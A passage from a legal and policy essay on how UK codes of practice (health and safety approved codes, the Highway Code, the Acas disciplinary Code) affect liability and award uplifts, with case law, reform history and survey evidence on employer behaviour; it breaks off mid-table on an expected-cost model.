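This settled the law without really answering the criticisms. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, note that the court dealt with the central issue in three paragraphs. They also report that around 8% of convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody, which makes it harder to defend the reverse burden on the grounds that the offences are minor and regulatory. The argument about expertise is stronger, because an employer that has used an unusual method is generally best placed to explain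 why it was safe. This is less true of a small nursing home with a faulty valve than of a chemical plant.

Davies and the 2021 case did not decide whether section 17 is compatible with the presumption of innocence. Section 17 is easier to justify than section 40 in that the prosecution must first prove a specific departure from a published document that the employer could have read. But it is harder to justify in that it can relieve the prosecution of proving things it must still prove under section 40, and a regulator writes the document.

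### Civil claims

An injured worker who sues cannot use the burden shift, because section 17(2) applies only to "criminal proceedings". The Act gives approved codes no special effect in civil claims, so they have a weaker statutory basis there than the Highway Code. A worker can still produce a code as ordinary evidence of what a reasonable employer would have known and done. An employer that ignored a well-known code may find that evidence hard to rebut, but the worker still has to prove negligence.

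Workers used to have a second way to sue that was often easier. The general duties in the 1974 Act have never given anyone a right to sue, but section 47 allowed people to sue for harm caused by a breach of safety regulations unless the regulations provided otherwise. Some regulations imposed strict liability, so an employer could be liable without being at fault. In Stark v Post Office (2000), a postman was thrown from his bicycle when part of the front brake broke. No reasonable inspection would have found the defect, but the Post Office was liable because the regulations required it to keep the bicycle in good repair.

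Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 reversed the general rule for breaches on or after 1 October 2013. A breach of safety regulations now gives a right to sue only where regulations specifically say so, as they do for some duties to new and expectant mothers. The government considered it unfair for employers to pay compensation when they had taken all reasonable precautions, and thought fear of such claims encouraged businesses to do more than the law required. A postman in Stark's position would now have to prove negligence, and would probably lose.

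The reform did not change section 17, and breaches of regulations can still be prosecuted. Codes also remain admissible in civil claims, where they arguably matter more than before. When workers could sue directly for a breach of regulations, the question was often just whether the employer had complied. In a negligence claim the court has to decide what was reasonable, and a code helps it do so. But codes are a poor substitute for the right to sue directly that workers lost, because they cannot make an employer liable for a defect that nobody could have found.

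### How Australia hardened its codes

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act gives codes a weaker effect than section 17 does. Most Australian states and territories have adopted the model Act with some changes. Under section 275, an approved code is admissible in a prosecution as evidence of whether the defendant complied with its duty. The court may treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it, and may rely on it when deciding what was reasonably practicable. A defendant can offer evidence that it used a different method that was at least as safe. The model Act also has no equivalent of section 40, so the prosecution must prove that the defendant failed to do what was reasonably practicable.

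Queensland went further on 1 July 2018, when section 26A of its Act began requiring those with safety duties either to follow an approved code or to manage the risk in another way that is at least as safe. The change came out of a review that the state government commissioned after four people died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park and two workers died at the Eagle Farm racecourse in Brisbane, both in October 2016. The review recommended restoring the status that codes had under Queensland's previous safety law, before the state adopted the model Act. New South Wales passed a similar requirement in 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

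"Equivalent" means something different in these two states than it does in Britain. A British employer that departs from a code must show that it still met the underlying legal requirement, while an employer in Queensland or New South Wales must match the standard of the code itself. This matters when a code sets a higher standard than the legal minimum, as the Robens committee thought codes should be able to do. In the ventilation example, monthly checks that were adequate but less safe than weekly ones could be a complete answer under section 17, but they would not satisfy the Queensland rule if the code required weekly checks.

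## How does the Acas Code change the size of an employment award?

The Highway Code and the approved safety codes mainly affect whether a defendant is liable. The Acas Code can also affect the size of the award, because the tribunal can raise or lower compensation by up to 25% once an employee has won.

### What the Code asks of each side

The Code sets out fairly basic steps for handling disciplinary and grievance cases. An employer that suspects misconduct or poor work should establish the facts, tell the employee what the problem is, and hold a meeting to which the employee can bring a companion. It should then make a decision and offer an appeal. An employee with a complaint should put it in writing to a manager who is not the subject of it. The employer should then hold a meeting, decide what to do, and allow an appeal.

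*Philip Rush v Wilts & Dorset Bus Company Ltd* (2025) shows how little an employer may have to do to comply with the Code. The bus company had met Rush to discuss his grievance, allowed him to bring a companion, and told him the outcome and his right to appeal. The employment tribunal awarded him about £200 in unpaid wages. It found no breach of the Code, so it refused an uplift, the usual name for an increase under the Code, which would have been at most about £50. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, agreed.

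### The conditions in section 207A

Section 207A of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* sets several conditions for changing an award. The first is that an employee has brought a claim of a type listed in Schedule A2 to the Act. The list includes unfair dismissal, discrimination at work and mistreatment of whistleblowers, and a minister can add or remove types of claim if both Houses of Parliament agree. British law also gives some rights to a wider group of "workers", which includes many casual staff. A worker who is not an employee can sue for discrimination, for example, but the tribunal cannot adjust the award.

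The claim must also concern a matter that the Code covers. According to Mondaq's *Acas code on disciplinary procedures may apply to more types of dismissal*, the Code excludes redundancies and the non-renewal of fixed-term contracts, which gives employers a reason to call a dismissal a redundancy. Rentplus, a housing provider, did so when it dismissed a senior manager, Susan Coulson. Laxton (2022), in *Sham Redundancy justifies the maximum 25% ACAS uplift*, says the company decided in March 2017 to dismiss her but did not tell her. It later announced a reorganisation, although its workforce was growing, and held consultation meetings. It rejected her grievance and dismissed her as redundant in August 2018. The tribunal found that both the redundancy and the grievance process were shams, and added 25% to her award.

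Rentplus appealed, arguing that the Code could not apply because it had given redundancy as the reason for dismissing Coulson. Judge Tayler held that an employer cannot "sidestep the application of the Acas Code by dressing up a dismissal". Rentplus had really dismissed Coulson because it was dissatisfied with her or her performance, so it should have used a fair disciplinary procedure.

The same approach protects whistleblowers. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *SPI Spirits (UK) Limited & Anor v Vladislav Zabelin* (2023), a drinks group's majority shareholder telephoned an executive who had objected to pay cuts during the pandemic, told him "forget about everything, I am firing you" and hung up. The judge held that the Code covers a dismissal for what the employer regards as misconduct, even if the tribunal later finds that the conduct was legally protected whistleblowing. Otherwise an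 employer could escape the uplift because the employee had done nothing wrong.

Some dismissals are harder to classify. In Phoenix House v Stockman (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the Code did not apply when an employer dismissed someone because working relationships had broken down. An employer can therefore still try to avoid the Code by arguing that it dismissed someone because colleagues could no longer work with them, rather than because of anything they had done.

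If the Code applies, the tribunal can increase the award only if it finds that the employer failed to follow the Code. The tribunal should normally identify the provisions that the employer broke, although in Coulson's case a finding that Rentplus had followed none of them was enough. In *Sharma v University of Portsmouth* (2025), reported by Employment Cases Update, the tribunal awarded a 10% uplift without considering all the breaches that the claimant alleged, and her appeal on that point succeeded.

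The failure must also be unreasonable. The Code allows for cases where employers need to adapt its guidance, and tribunals consider an employer's size and resources. For example, a firm with only one manager might reasonably let that manager hear an appeal against their own decision, but a large company would find that hard to justify.

Finally, the tribunal must consider it "just and equitable" to change the award, and must choose a percentage. If an employee wins £40,000 and the tribunal adds 15% for the employer's failure, the employee receives an extra £6,000. If the employee was at fault instead, perhaps by unreasonably refusing to attend a disciplinary meeting, a 15% reduction would cut the award to £34,000.

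If the employee loses the claim, there is no award to increase for the employer's breaches of the Code, however serious, or to reduce for the employee's. Even if the employee wins, the increase may be small. In the Employment Tribunal case *Mrs R Karra v Cube Manufacturing Limited* (2022), the employer had completely failed to follow the Code, but the maximum increase of 25% on a compensatory award of £7,464 comes to £1,866.

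Sometimes an individual and the company are both liable for the uplift. The shareholder who fired Zabelin was jointly liable for the whole award, including a 20% uplift, because he was personally responsible for the company's failure to follow the Code.

### How tribunals choose the percentage

The leading case, Wardle v Credit Agricole, arose under the pre-2009 rules, which normally required an uplift of 10% to 50%. Wardle worked in London for a French bank and complained of race discrimination after it promoted a French candidate. The bank then dismissed him without following the required procedure. Old Square Chambers' *Wardle v. Credit Agricole Corporate & Investment Bank* (2011), a summary of the main judgment, reports that the tribunal assessed his compensation at almost £180,000 and added the maximum 50%. The Employment Appeal Tribunal cut the uplift to 10%.

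The Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should first choose a percentage that matches the seriousness of the breach, then work out the sum and consider whether it is disproportionate. The judges thought the bank's breaches deserved an uplift of about 30%, but that even this produced too large a sum. They suggested that most people would be concerned if an uplift for purely procedural failings exceeded the maximum award for injured feelings, which was then a little over £25,000. After the parties had agreed the remaining figures, the court's supplementary judgment, *Wardle v Credit Agricole Corporate and Investment Bank* (2011), set the uplift at 15% of £124,178, or just under £19,000.

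A tribunal following this approach may need to know the compensation before it sets the percentage. In Banerjee v Royal Bank of Canada, a tribunal set an uplift of 25% before it heard any evidence about the claimant's losses. The appeal judge said tribunals should hear that evidence first when the sum might be large.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal examined the current 25% limit more closely in *Slade v Biggs* (2021). Mrs Biggs and Ms Stewart worked for a company that ran wedding venues linked to Sir Benjamin Slade. When both became pregnant in 2017, he decided to force them out. The company paid Mrs Biggs's maternity pay late and ignored her grievance, and she resigned. It accused Ms Stewart of misconduct on what the tribunal called "absolutely trumped up" charges. After she gave birth prematurely, the company dismissed her without a hearing, in a letter that backdated the dismissal to the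 day before the birth.

The tribunal awarded both women the full 25%, and Mr Justice Griffiths upheld it. He suggested that tribunals could ask four questions in future:

1. Is it just and equitable to award any uplift?
2. If so, what percentage is just and equitable, up to 25%?
3. Does the uplift overlap with other awards, such as compensation for injured feelings, and does the tribunal need to adjust for this?
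4. Is the resulting sum of money disproportionate, and if so, what further change is needed?

The third question is about double counting. In an earlier case, Base Childrenswear v Otshudi, the tribunal relied on an employer's failure to deal with a grievance both when it awarded aggravated damages (extra compensation for especially offensive conduct) and when it applied the uplift. The appeal judge took £1,000 off the aggravated damages to correct the overlap. Slade's lawyers wanted a similar reduction, but Griffiths thought it artificial to divide up the awards so precisely. An ignored grievance was only one part of the campaign against Mrs Biggs, and he considered any overlap too small to measure.

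He also saw no problem with the size of the uplifts, which were just over £11,000 for Mrs Biggs and just under £15,500 for Ms Stewart, well below what each received for injury to feelings.

The outcome was very different in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Sheikholeslami v The University of Edinburgh* (2026). The university dismissed Roya Sheikholeslami, a professor of chemical engineering, in 2012 after a long period of sick leave. It had followed no procedure for her dismissal or her grievance. In 2020 a tribunal awarded her less than £100,000, including uplifts of 25% on some items that were worth about £12,000 together. After an appeal, a new tribunal increased her compensation to more than £1.7 million but cut the uplift to 2.5%.

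At 2.5%, the increase was £18,569 on the £742,777 then before the tribunal, or about £30,000 once it also covered her pension and future losses. The university calculated that 25% would have come to more than £330,000. Sheikholeslami argued that the first tribunal had already settled the percentage. Lady Poole replied that a tribunal has to set the percentage in light of the whole sum, so a new sum required a new decision. If the 2020 decision had been binding, its much smaller sum would have been binding too. Even the university accepted that 2.5% was on the low side, but Lady Poole held that the tribunal was entitled to choose it.

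Abbey National v Chagger, decided under the pre-2009 rules, is an older precedent for such a low figure. The tribunal added only 2% to an award that included more than £1.3 million for future earnings. The Court of Appeal sent the award back for other reasons, but agreed that the award's size could justify an increase below the normal 10% minimum.

| Case | Sum the percentage applied to | Percentage | Sum added |
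|---|---|---|---|
| Karra | £7,464 | 25% | Just under £1,900 |
| Slade (Ms Stewart) | About £62,000 | 25% | Just under £15,500 |
| Wardle | £124,178 | 15% | Just under £19,000 |
| Sheikholeslami | About £1.2 million, including pension and future losses | 2.5% | About £30,000 |
| Chagger (first tribunal) | More than £1.3 million | 2% | At least £26,000 |

The percentages in the last four cases vary widely, but the uplifts all come to between about £15,000 and £30,000. On these figures, the uplift in a large case is more like a fixed penalty than a percentage. These are only a few cases, though, and *SPI Spirits* does not fit the pattern. Zabelin's award was about £1.6 million after the 20% uplift and an allowance for tax, so the uplift was probably well over £100,000. The uplift survived the appeal, but the employer had not argued that the final sum was disproportionate, so the case is weak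 authority for large uplifts.

An employer facing a claim for £1 million therefore cannot predict with much confidence what ignoring the Code would cost. An appeal court might accept an uplift of 25%, which would add £250,000, or one of 2.5%, which would add £25,000.

### Does the uplift compensate or punish?

The uplift can compensate an employee who never gets a hearing for losing the chance to persuade the employer not to dismiss them. But the tribunal does not try to measure the value of that chance. The percentage depends largely on how badly the employer behaved, and judges have repeatedly acknowledged that this makes the uplift partly punitive. Griffiths thought that Slade's conduct was malicious enough to justify the full 25% as punishment alone, in which case it could not overlap with compensation for injured feelings.

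A percentage is a strange way to set a punishment, because the amount depends on how much the employee lost. Suppose two employers each dismiss someone without a hearing, one a shop assistant who loses £8,000 and the other a banker who loses £1 million. At 25%, the first employer pays an extra £2,000 and the second an extra £250,000 for the same failure. In Wardle, the Court of Appeal was concerned that the public would not respect very large payments for purely procedural wrongs. That concern is fair, particularly since the banker has already received full compensation for the dismissal itself.

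Griffiths was more wary of reductions. He accepted that tribunals must reduce a wholly disproportionate sum, but objected to giving those who pay large awards a ceiling that Parliament never enacted. He also rejected using past cases to find a threshold above which the percentage should fall. The 25% limit, which replaced a maximum of 50%, took effect in 2009, two years before the Court of Appeal decided Wardle under the old rules. In support of his view, Griffiths mistakenly said that Parliament made this cut after Wardle, and took it as a sign of what Parliament considered proportionate in the most serious cases. The lower limit may still be evidence of that, even though it was not a response to Wardle.

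Keeping the percentage low on large awards also weakens the uplift as an incentive, which was its stated purpose. Seery (2026), in *How should the ACAS uplift be applied in high value discrimination cases?*, points out that a low percentage can still be a substantial sanction when compensation is high. The £30,000 uplift was substantial on its own, but it was less than 2% of what the University of Edinburgh already owed. An employer facing a claim of that size has much more reason to worry about losing than about the uplift.

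Large awards mostly come from discrimination and whistleblowing claims, because the law caps the compensatory award for ordinary unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for removing that cap, so tribunals may have to decide more often how far to limit the uplift on large awards.

### The 2026 draft Code

On 30 July 2026, Acas began consulting on a new draft of the Code, the first full revision since 2009. Acas estimates that formal procedures cost UK employers about £2.36 billion a year, and it wants more disputes to end informally. The existing Code discusses informal resolution only in its foreword, which is not part of the statutory code. The draft moves this guidance into the Code itself, so that tribunals could consider it when deciding whether to adjust an award.

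Under the draft, an employer that calls a formal disciplinary meeting should say what it has done to resolve the matter informally, or why it has done nothing. A worker who raises a formal grievance should do the same and, if possible, suggest a solution.

These changes would give both sides more to argue about. A tribunal can easily check whether an employer held a meeting or offered an appeal, but it is harder to judge whether someone made a reasonable attempt at an informal conversation. An employee complaining of harassment, for example, may have good reasons to go straight to a formal grievance. The draft would let them explain those reasons, and a tribunal could reduce their award only if it found that skipping the informal conversation was unreasonable.

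Small differences in wording will affect what counts as a failure. The draft calls manager training "good practice" and avoids the word "should", because some employers may lack the resources to provide it. The draft replaces "employee" with "worker" in most places, but section 207A would still allow adjustments only for employees. An employer that refused a casual worker a hearing could therefore breach the new Code without risking an uplift. Acas asked whether the Code or its guidance should address the use of AI in disciplinary and grievance processes.

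The consultation closed on 23 September 2026. Chapman (2026), in *Acas publishes consultation on updated UK draft Code of Practice*, noted in August that there was no indication of when the new Code would take effect. Any final version needs the minister's approval and must go before Parliament. Tribunals will apply the existing Code until the new one takes effect.

### Dismissal and re-engagement

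Section 207A covers any code issued under the same chapter of the 1992 Act that deals mainly with procedures for resolving disputes, whether or not Acas wrote it. This includes the government's Code of Practice on Dismissal and Re-engagement, in force since July 2024, which concerns "fire and rehire". In this practice, an employer dismisses staff who will not accept new terms and offers to re-employ them on those terms. The government announced the code in March 2022, soon after P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without warning. Under the code, an employer should consult staff for as long as reasonably possible and contact Acas before raising the prospect of dismissals. The employer should not threaten dismissal merely as a bargaining tactic.

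In January 2025 the government extended the adjustment to protective awards by adding them to Schedule A2. A tribunal can make a protective award when an employer plans at least 20 redundancies or fire-and-rehire dismissals without properly consulting a union or other staff representatives. Each affected employee receives a set number of days' pay.

The extension can greatly increase an employer's total liability. If 500 employees each receive £4,000, the awards come to £2 million and a 25% uplift adds £500,000, but each employee receives only an extra £1,000. The leading cases on proportionality concerned awards to individuals, and in *Slade* the judge considered each woman's uplift separately. A tribunal might therefore accept the full 25% here, although it would probably be reluctant to add £500,000 to one person's £2 million award. If so, the uplift would be a much stronger sanction for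 mistreating a whole workforce than for mistreating a single highly paid employee.

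## Do these codes change how people and employers behave?

By 2011 almost nine in ten British workplaces had a written disciplinary procedure of the kind that the Acas Code describes. The reason is less clear. Employers may have wanted to avoid a higher award, found the Code's advice useful, or feared losing an unfair dismissal claim. The closest thing to a test is the period from 2004 to 2009, when employment law made a basic procedure compulsory and then went back to relying on a code.

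### The compulsory procedures of 2004

The compulsory procedures began in October 2004, after businesses complained about a rising number of vexatious claims, according to The Independent's *Government orders fresh review of employment tribunals*. The government hoped fewer disputes would reach a tribunal if every employer had a procedure for handling them. The employers without one were mainly small firms. *The management of discipline and grievances in British workplaces* (Wood, Saundry and Latreille, 2017) reports that in 2004 almost a quarter of workplaces with five to nine employees had no procedure for discipline or dismissal.

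An employer considering a dismissal had to set out the problem in writing, hold a meeting and offer an appeal. An employee with a grievance had to start a similar process before going to a tribunal. According to BERR's *Resolving disputes in the workplace consultation* (2008), the business department's response to a public consultation, a dismissal without the three steps was automatically unfair. If either side skipped a step, the tribunal also had to change the award by 10% to 50%, so an employer that skipped one and owed £20,000 would have to pay another £2,000 to £10,000. If the employee had not raised the grievance first, the tribunal could reject the claim without a hearing.

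The reform also made the law more lenient about other procedural failings. Before 2004, a dismissal could be unfair because the employer had not followed a proper procedure, even if following it would have changed nothing. The tribunal would reduce the compensation to reflect the chance that the employee would have lost the job anyway. From 2004, an employer that had completed the three steps could defend a breach of any other procedure by showing that following it would have made no difference. Wood and colleagues cite several labour lawyers who called this a levelling down, because many employers' procedures already went further than the legal minimum.

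If the procedures had worked as intended, tribunal claims should have fallen. *‘Deliver us from employment tribunal hell’?* (Renton, 2008) gives the number of claims in each year.

| Year (April to March) | Tribunal claims | Compulsory procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 130,408 | No |
| 2001–02 | 112,227 | No |
| 2002–03 | 98,617 | No |
| 2003–04 | 115,042 | No |
| 2004–05 | 86,189 | From October 2004 |
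| 2005–06 | 115,039 | Yes |
| 2006–07 | 132,577 | Yes |

Claims fell by a quarter in 2004–05, but the next year the number was within three claims of the 2003–04 total. Some of the fall was probably due to delay, because employees now had to raise a grievance before they could claim. Claims had also fallen by almost 32,000 between 2000–01 and 2002–03, without any compulsory procedures, so a one-year drop is weak evidence that the rules were working.

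The later rise in claims is only weak evidence that the severe penalties were doing harm. Sex discrimination and equal pay made up about 30% of all claims in 2006–07, compared with 7% in 1999–2000. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the earlier year's categories add up to more than 100%, but the increase is too large for this difference in counting to explain all of it. Some equal pay claims involved large groups of workers and had little to do with whether an employer had held a disciplinary meeting. The figures show at most that severe penalties did not produce a lasting fall in claims.

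### The Gibbons Review and the return to a code

In December 2006 the government asked Michael Gibbons, a former power company executive, to review the system. In March 2007 he recommended repealing the procedures completely. HRZone's *Could the dispute resolution regulations be abolished?* quotes him as saying that the intentions behind them "were sound" but that their unintended consequences had outweighed their benefits.

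His main complaint was that the procedures made disputes more formal. Brightmine's 2007 summary, *Review of employment dispute resolution*, sets out his reasoning. A procedural mistake could be expensive, so both sides concentrated on getting the procedure right instead of looking for a solution. Employees often went to a lawyer when they had to write the grievance letter. In a small business, the manager who had made the decision might also have to hear the appeal, which made the appeal of little use.

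Employers told the government much the same. They were often unsure whether a complaint legally counted as a grievance, so they treated even minor complaints formally. Royal Mail said this took up time on matters it could otherwise have "nipped in the bud". Lawyers also found the rules difficult, and the Law Society of Scotland's *First in the class* complained that hardly a week passed without a new decision on what the rules meant.

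This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was not especially strong. Gibbons relied on anecdotes for his finding that people were consulting lawyers earlier. In the government's consultation, 76% of those who answered the question on repeal supported it and 20% opposed it, but employers were heavily represented and most of the lawyers who responded acted mainly for employers. Several trade unions opposed repeal because they valued having one required procedure in every workplace.

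Renton, a researcher and former union official, thought that employers' complaints had influenced the government too much. Claims had risen roughly tenfold since 1972, but there was still less than one a year for every 200 workers, or 0.5%, compared with 0.7% in France and 1.5% in Germany, according to an Acas report he cites. He thought claims had risen over the long term largely because strikes had declined and conflict at work needed another outlet. He also argued that cases were expensive for employers partly because they chose to spend heavily on lawyers. These points weaken the assumption that a large number of claims meant the system was failing, though they don't disprove what Gibbons said about formality.

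The consultation also asked whether a new code would need a penalty behind it. Of those who answered, 80% wanted some mechanism to encourage people to follow it. Tesco argued that unscrupulous employers and employees would otherwise have no reason to try. The Road Haulage Association disagreed, saying that the prospect of a tribunal was "deterrent enough". The Law Society and the CBI, the main employers' organisation, thought it would be enough for tribunals to take the code into account, as they already did with Acas codes.

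The government kept an award adjustment but made it discretionary and cut the maximum to the present 25%. It rejected a proposal to make people who ignored the code pay the other side's legal costs, because employers might use that threat to frighten employees into withdrawing their claims. The new Acas Code replaced the compulsory procedures in April 2009 but kept the same three steps, so the basic advice hardly changed while the penalties became much milder.

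### What employers did after the repeal

If employers had kept their procedures mainly because they were compelled to, some should have dropped them after 2009. Wood and colleagues looked for this by comparing the 2011 Workplace Employment Relations Study, a national survey, with the previous survey, from 2004. In 2011, interviewers questioned the senior manager responsible for staff at about 2,700 workplaces with at least five employees, across most industries. Of the workplaces approached, 46% took part.

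They found no decline in workplace procedures. The share of workplaces with a written disciplinary procedure rose from 84% to 89%, mostly because of increases in smaller workplaces. The article gives two conflicting figures for grievance procedures in 2011, 82% and 89%. The higher figure is probably right, because it fits the separate percentages for workplaces with and without a recognised union.

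Managers also reported following the three steps more often. The share who said they always took all three rose from 73% to 81% for disciplinary cases, but only from 42% to 44% for grievances. The share who took all three steps in some grievances rose from 28% to 38%. In the smallest size group, whose employers Gibbons most wanted to free from formal procedures, 22% of workplaces followed the steps more closely than before, compared with 15% or fewer in each of the larger groups.

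The survey cannot establish that a mild incentive works as well as a severe one, because the compulsory rules were introduced and repealed between or during the two sets of interviews. The figures would look the same if the use of procedures had risen sharply until 2009 and then fallen a little. Researchers who analysed the 2004 survey estimated that the compulsory rules had led to only "small increases" in the use of the three steps, but some of the interviews took place before the rules began. The managers interviewed were also describing their own conduct, and may have exaggerated how consistently they followed good practice.

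Wood and colleagues also tested whether more formal workplaces had more disputes. They measured disciplinary sanctions, dismissals, grievances and tribunal claims per 100 employees over the previous year. Having a written procedure made no significant difference to any of these. Workplaces that always followed the three steps in disciplinary cases had a higher dismissal rate, even after allowing for differences such as size, industry and the effects of the recession, but they did not have significantly more sanctions. Formality was not significantly related to grievances or claims.

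The link with dismissals gives Gibbons some support, but the researchers thought it more likely that employers had learned from frequent disputes to follow procedures carefully. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether the disputes or the careful procedures came first. It also cannot fully test Gibbons's concern, because a workplace could have the same number of grievances as before and still spend far more time on each, with lawyers involved from the beginning.

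Formality has persisted since the compulsory rules ended. In its 2026 consultation on a new Code, Acas warned that people can still feel "locked into" formal steps, and estimated that resolving a dispute informally costs about a tenth as much as resolving it formally. This suggests that the penalties in the 2004 rules were only part of the problem Gibbons described.

Mediation and the three steps can be used to roughly compare advice without legal effect and advice with it. The 2009 Code recommended mediation only in its non-statutory foreword, so an employer that ignored the suggestion did not risk an uplift. In 2011 about 62% of workplaces with written procedures provided for mediation by an impartial third party, but only 17% of workplaces that had dealt with a grievance in the past year had used it. Employers were much more likely to follow the three steps, which did have legal effect.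 The comparison is not fair, though, because mediation costs money and needs both sides to agree, whereas almost any manager can hold a meeting.

### Who knows about the Acas Code?

An incentive can work only if people know about it. Two studies for Acas explored this through interviews and group discussions. They help explain people's motives but cannot show how common each motive is.

Rahim, Brown and Graham (2011), in *Evaluation of the Acas Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures*, interviewed 36 employers, employees and employee representatives. Most knew that employers should use the Code when writing policies and handling cases, but fewer understood its legal status. Some had difficulty distinguishing its status from that of the compulsory procedures. Line managers knew less about the Code than human resources staff did, and employee representatives said that some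 employers had never heard of it.

The researchers identified six factors that affected whether an employer had reviewed its policies in response to the new Code. Two were whether the employer knew that tribunals could adjust awards and what it believed about its legal obligations. The rest were more practical, such as whether it had the time and money for a review, how many cases it dealt with and whether it thought its existing procedure worked. The award adjustment therefore influenced some employers, but 36 interviews cannot show whether it mattered more than having time for a review.

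A larger Acas poll, which Wood and colleagues cite, covered 1,001 private firms in early 2011. Of the firms that knew of the Code and had introduced or changed a procedure since 2009, 82% said they did so in response to it. Those firms made up just under 30% of all firms with formal procedures. The poll does not separate firms that were worried about an uplift from those that just wanted an up-to-date model to copy.

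In 2014 and 2015, Saundry, Adam and colleagues held 25 focus groups and 20 individual interviews with a total of 158 managers, HR practitioners, union representatives and employment lawyers. Line managers and owners of small firms knew very little about the Code and relied on company policy, their HR department or outside advisers. One HR practitioner said the other managers in the organisation "certainly don't read" Acas's codes.

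The people who wrote the policies knew the Code well and usually started from it, adding their own rules. One said an employer that had not followed the Code would be on "a bit of a sticky wicket" at a tribunal. Lawyers sent copies to clients who had no staff handbook. Union representatives used it to persuade employers, partly because Acas is impartial, and one called it "our only lever with some employers".

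Low awareness among managers is therefore less damaging than it appears. A supervisor who follows the company's disciplinary policy may be following the Code without knowing it exists, and only the person who wrote the policy needed to know about the uplift. This works less well in small firms with no HR department, where the owner may first hear of the Code from a lawyer when a dispute is already serious.

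Relying on specialists also tends to make procedures more formal. Saundry and colleagues found that some HR staff did not trust managers to handle problems well, so they added formal requirements to the supposedly informal stages. The 2026 draft Code could have a similar effect, because a cautious HR department would probably ask managers to keep a record of every informal conversation.

### What happens when claims become less likely

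The best clue to how much legal effect matters comes from changes to the underlying claim. Few workplaces had written disciplinary procedures before employees gained the right to claim unfair dismissal in the early 1970s. By 1980, 83% of workplaces with at least 25 employees had them, and by 1984, 90% did. The first Acas Code, published in 1977, probably helped employers decide what to put in their procedures, but researchers attribute the spread of procedures mainly to the threat of tribunal claims.

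The government later made claims harder to bring while leaving the Code's advice and the 25% limit in place. In April 2012 it began requiring most employees to work for an employer for two years, rather than one, before they could claim unfair dismissal. In July 2013 it introduced tribunal fees, which lasted until 2017. Claims by individuals fell to 10,588 in the second half of 2013–14, less than 40% of the number a year earlier.

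Some of the people Saundry and colleagues interviewed said these changes had made a difference, which suggests that employers had not followed the Code only because it was good advice. One HR practitioner admitted that the organisation now ended more probationary periods and no longer insisted on months of evidence first. Another described an employer that dismissed a man three weeks before he reached two years' service and openly told him that it had followed no process and did not have to. One lawyer had clients who were cutting their HR departments because they saw less need for them.

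Other employers changed little. Several lawyers said that large companies cared more about their reputation than about tribunal claims, and one reported that some clients were spending the money they saved on improving how they handled disputes. Saundry and colleagues concluded that the changes had mostly reinforced what employers were already inclined to do. Employers that had tended to "hire and fire" could now do so with less risk, and those that wanted to be seen as good employers continued to follow a fair process.

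These are impressions from people who volunteered to take part, at a time when public spending cuts and a new conciliation scheme were also affecting disputes. They still come closer than the national survey to separating the effect of the Code's legal force from that of its advice, because the advice stayed the same. They suggest that legal force matters most for employers who would otherwise not bother to follow the advice, and that its influence depends heavily on whether the employee can realistically bring a claim.

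### Awards that employers never pay

Few disputes reach an award that a tribunal could adjust. Renton cites one estimate that only about 6% of workers who have a problem with their rights at work bring a claim. Of the unfair dismissal cases that ended in 2006–07, 35% settled through Acas and 33% were withdrawn. Employees won about 10% at a hearing and another 2% by default, usually because the employer submitted no defence. The possibility of an uplift may still have increased some settlements, but nobody recorded by how much.

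Winning does not guarantee payment either. IFF Research's *Payment of Tribunal Awards 2013 Study* (2013) covered 1,200 people in England, Wales and Scotland who had been awarded money at a tribunal roughly five to twenty months before the researchers drew their sample. Of these, 49% had been paid in full, 16% had been paid in part, and 35% had received nothing.

A 25% uplift on the median award of £2,600 would be £650. An employer that pays none of the award won't pay the uplift either, so raising the maximum to 50% would make no difference to it. Some of the part-payments may have come from a government fund that covers certain debts to employees, up to a limit, when an employer is insolvent.

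Of the claimants who were not paid, 37% said the employer was insolvent, which was the most common reason given. More than half of this group believed the business was trading again under another name or in another place. Some may have been wrong, but where they were right, the owners had avoided the award while carrying on the business.

Forcing an employer to pay was also difficult. Of the claimants whose employers paid nothing voluntarily, 46% tried to enforce the award, and only about half of those recovered anything. Many of those who did not try did not know how. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of these employers had still paid nothing by the time of the survey.

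Most of the successful claims were against private employers with fewer than 50 staff. Small employers were also the least likely to follow the three steps, so the uplift may have the least effect on the employers who most need to change. The problem is much less serious for a large company that will certainly pay what it owes. The study predates reforms in July 2013 meant to encourage faster payment, so the percentages may have changed since.

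### Drivers and workplace safety

The Highway Code is harder to test than the Acas Code. The AA's poll about the 2022 changes measured only awareness, and a driver who knows that pedestrians waiting at a junction have priority may still not stop for them. Even a study of drivers at junctions before and after January 2022 would not isolate the code's legal effect. The revision changed only the advice, so any improvement would show that people had responded to the new rules or the publicity about them, but not that they were worried about how a court might use a breach.

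Drivers also have stronger reasons to be careful, including their own safety and the risk of prosecution. The code's legal effect has stayed almost the same since 1930, so researchers have no recent change to study.

The main difficulty with approved health and safety codes is separating the effect of the burden shift from that of inspectors' work. An employer that has never heard of section 17 may follow a code because of HSE's assurance about compliance, or because an inspector told it to. A survey that found high compliance would not show why employers complied. Serious prosecutions are also a poor guide, because they involve the employers that failed. Faltec's case, for example, does not show how many other companies followed the legionella code.

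Queensland's reform of July 2018 would be a better test, because it changed the legal force of approved codes more than their advice. Researchers could compare injuries and inspection results before and after that date with those in Australian states that kept the weaker rule. They would have to account for the deaths that prompted the reform, which drew attention to safety and might have made employers more careful even without a change in the law.

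## When is an adjustment to liability strong enough to matter?

The evidence on behaviour is thin, but simple arithmetic can suggest which adjustments might change a firm's decision about whether to follow a code. A firm that ignores the code will pay an average of p × q × D in claims, where p is the chance that the breach leads to a claim, q is the chance that the claim succeeds, and D is the sum the firm actually pays if it loses.

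Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used a similar formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). He multiplied the chance of an accident by the chance that someone sues and by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. His model needs no separate q because anyone who sues for harm wins.

If p is 0.1, q is 0.3 and D is £10 million, the expected cost is £300,000. These figures and the effects of the three designs below are illustrative.

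| Design | Term it changes | Change | Expected cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal effect | None | None | £300,000 | None |
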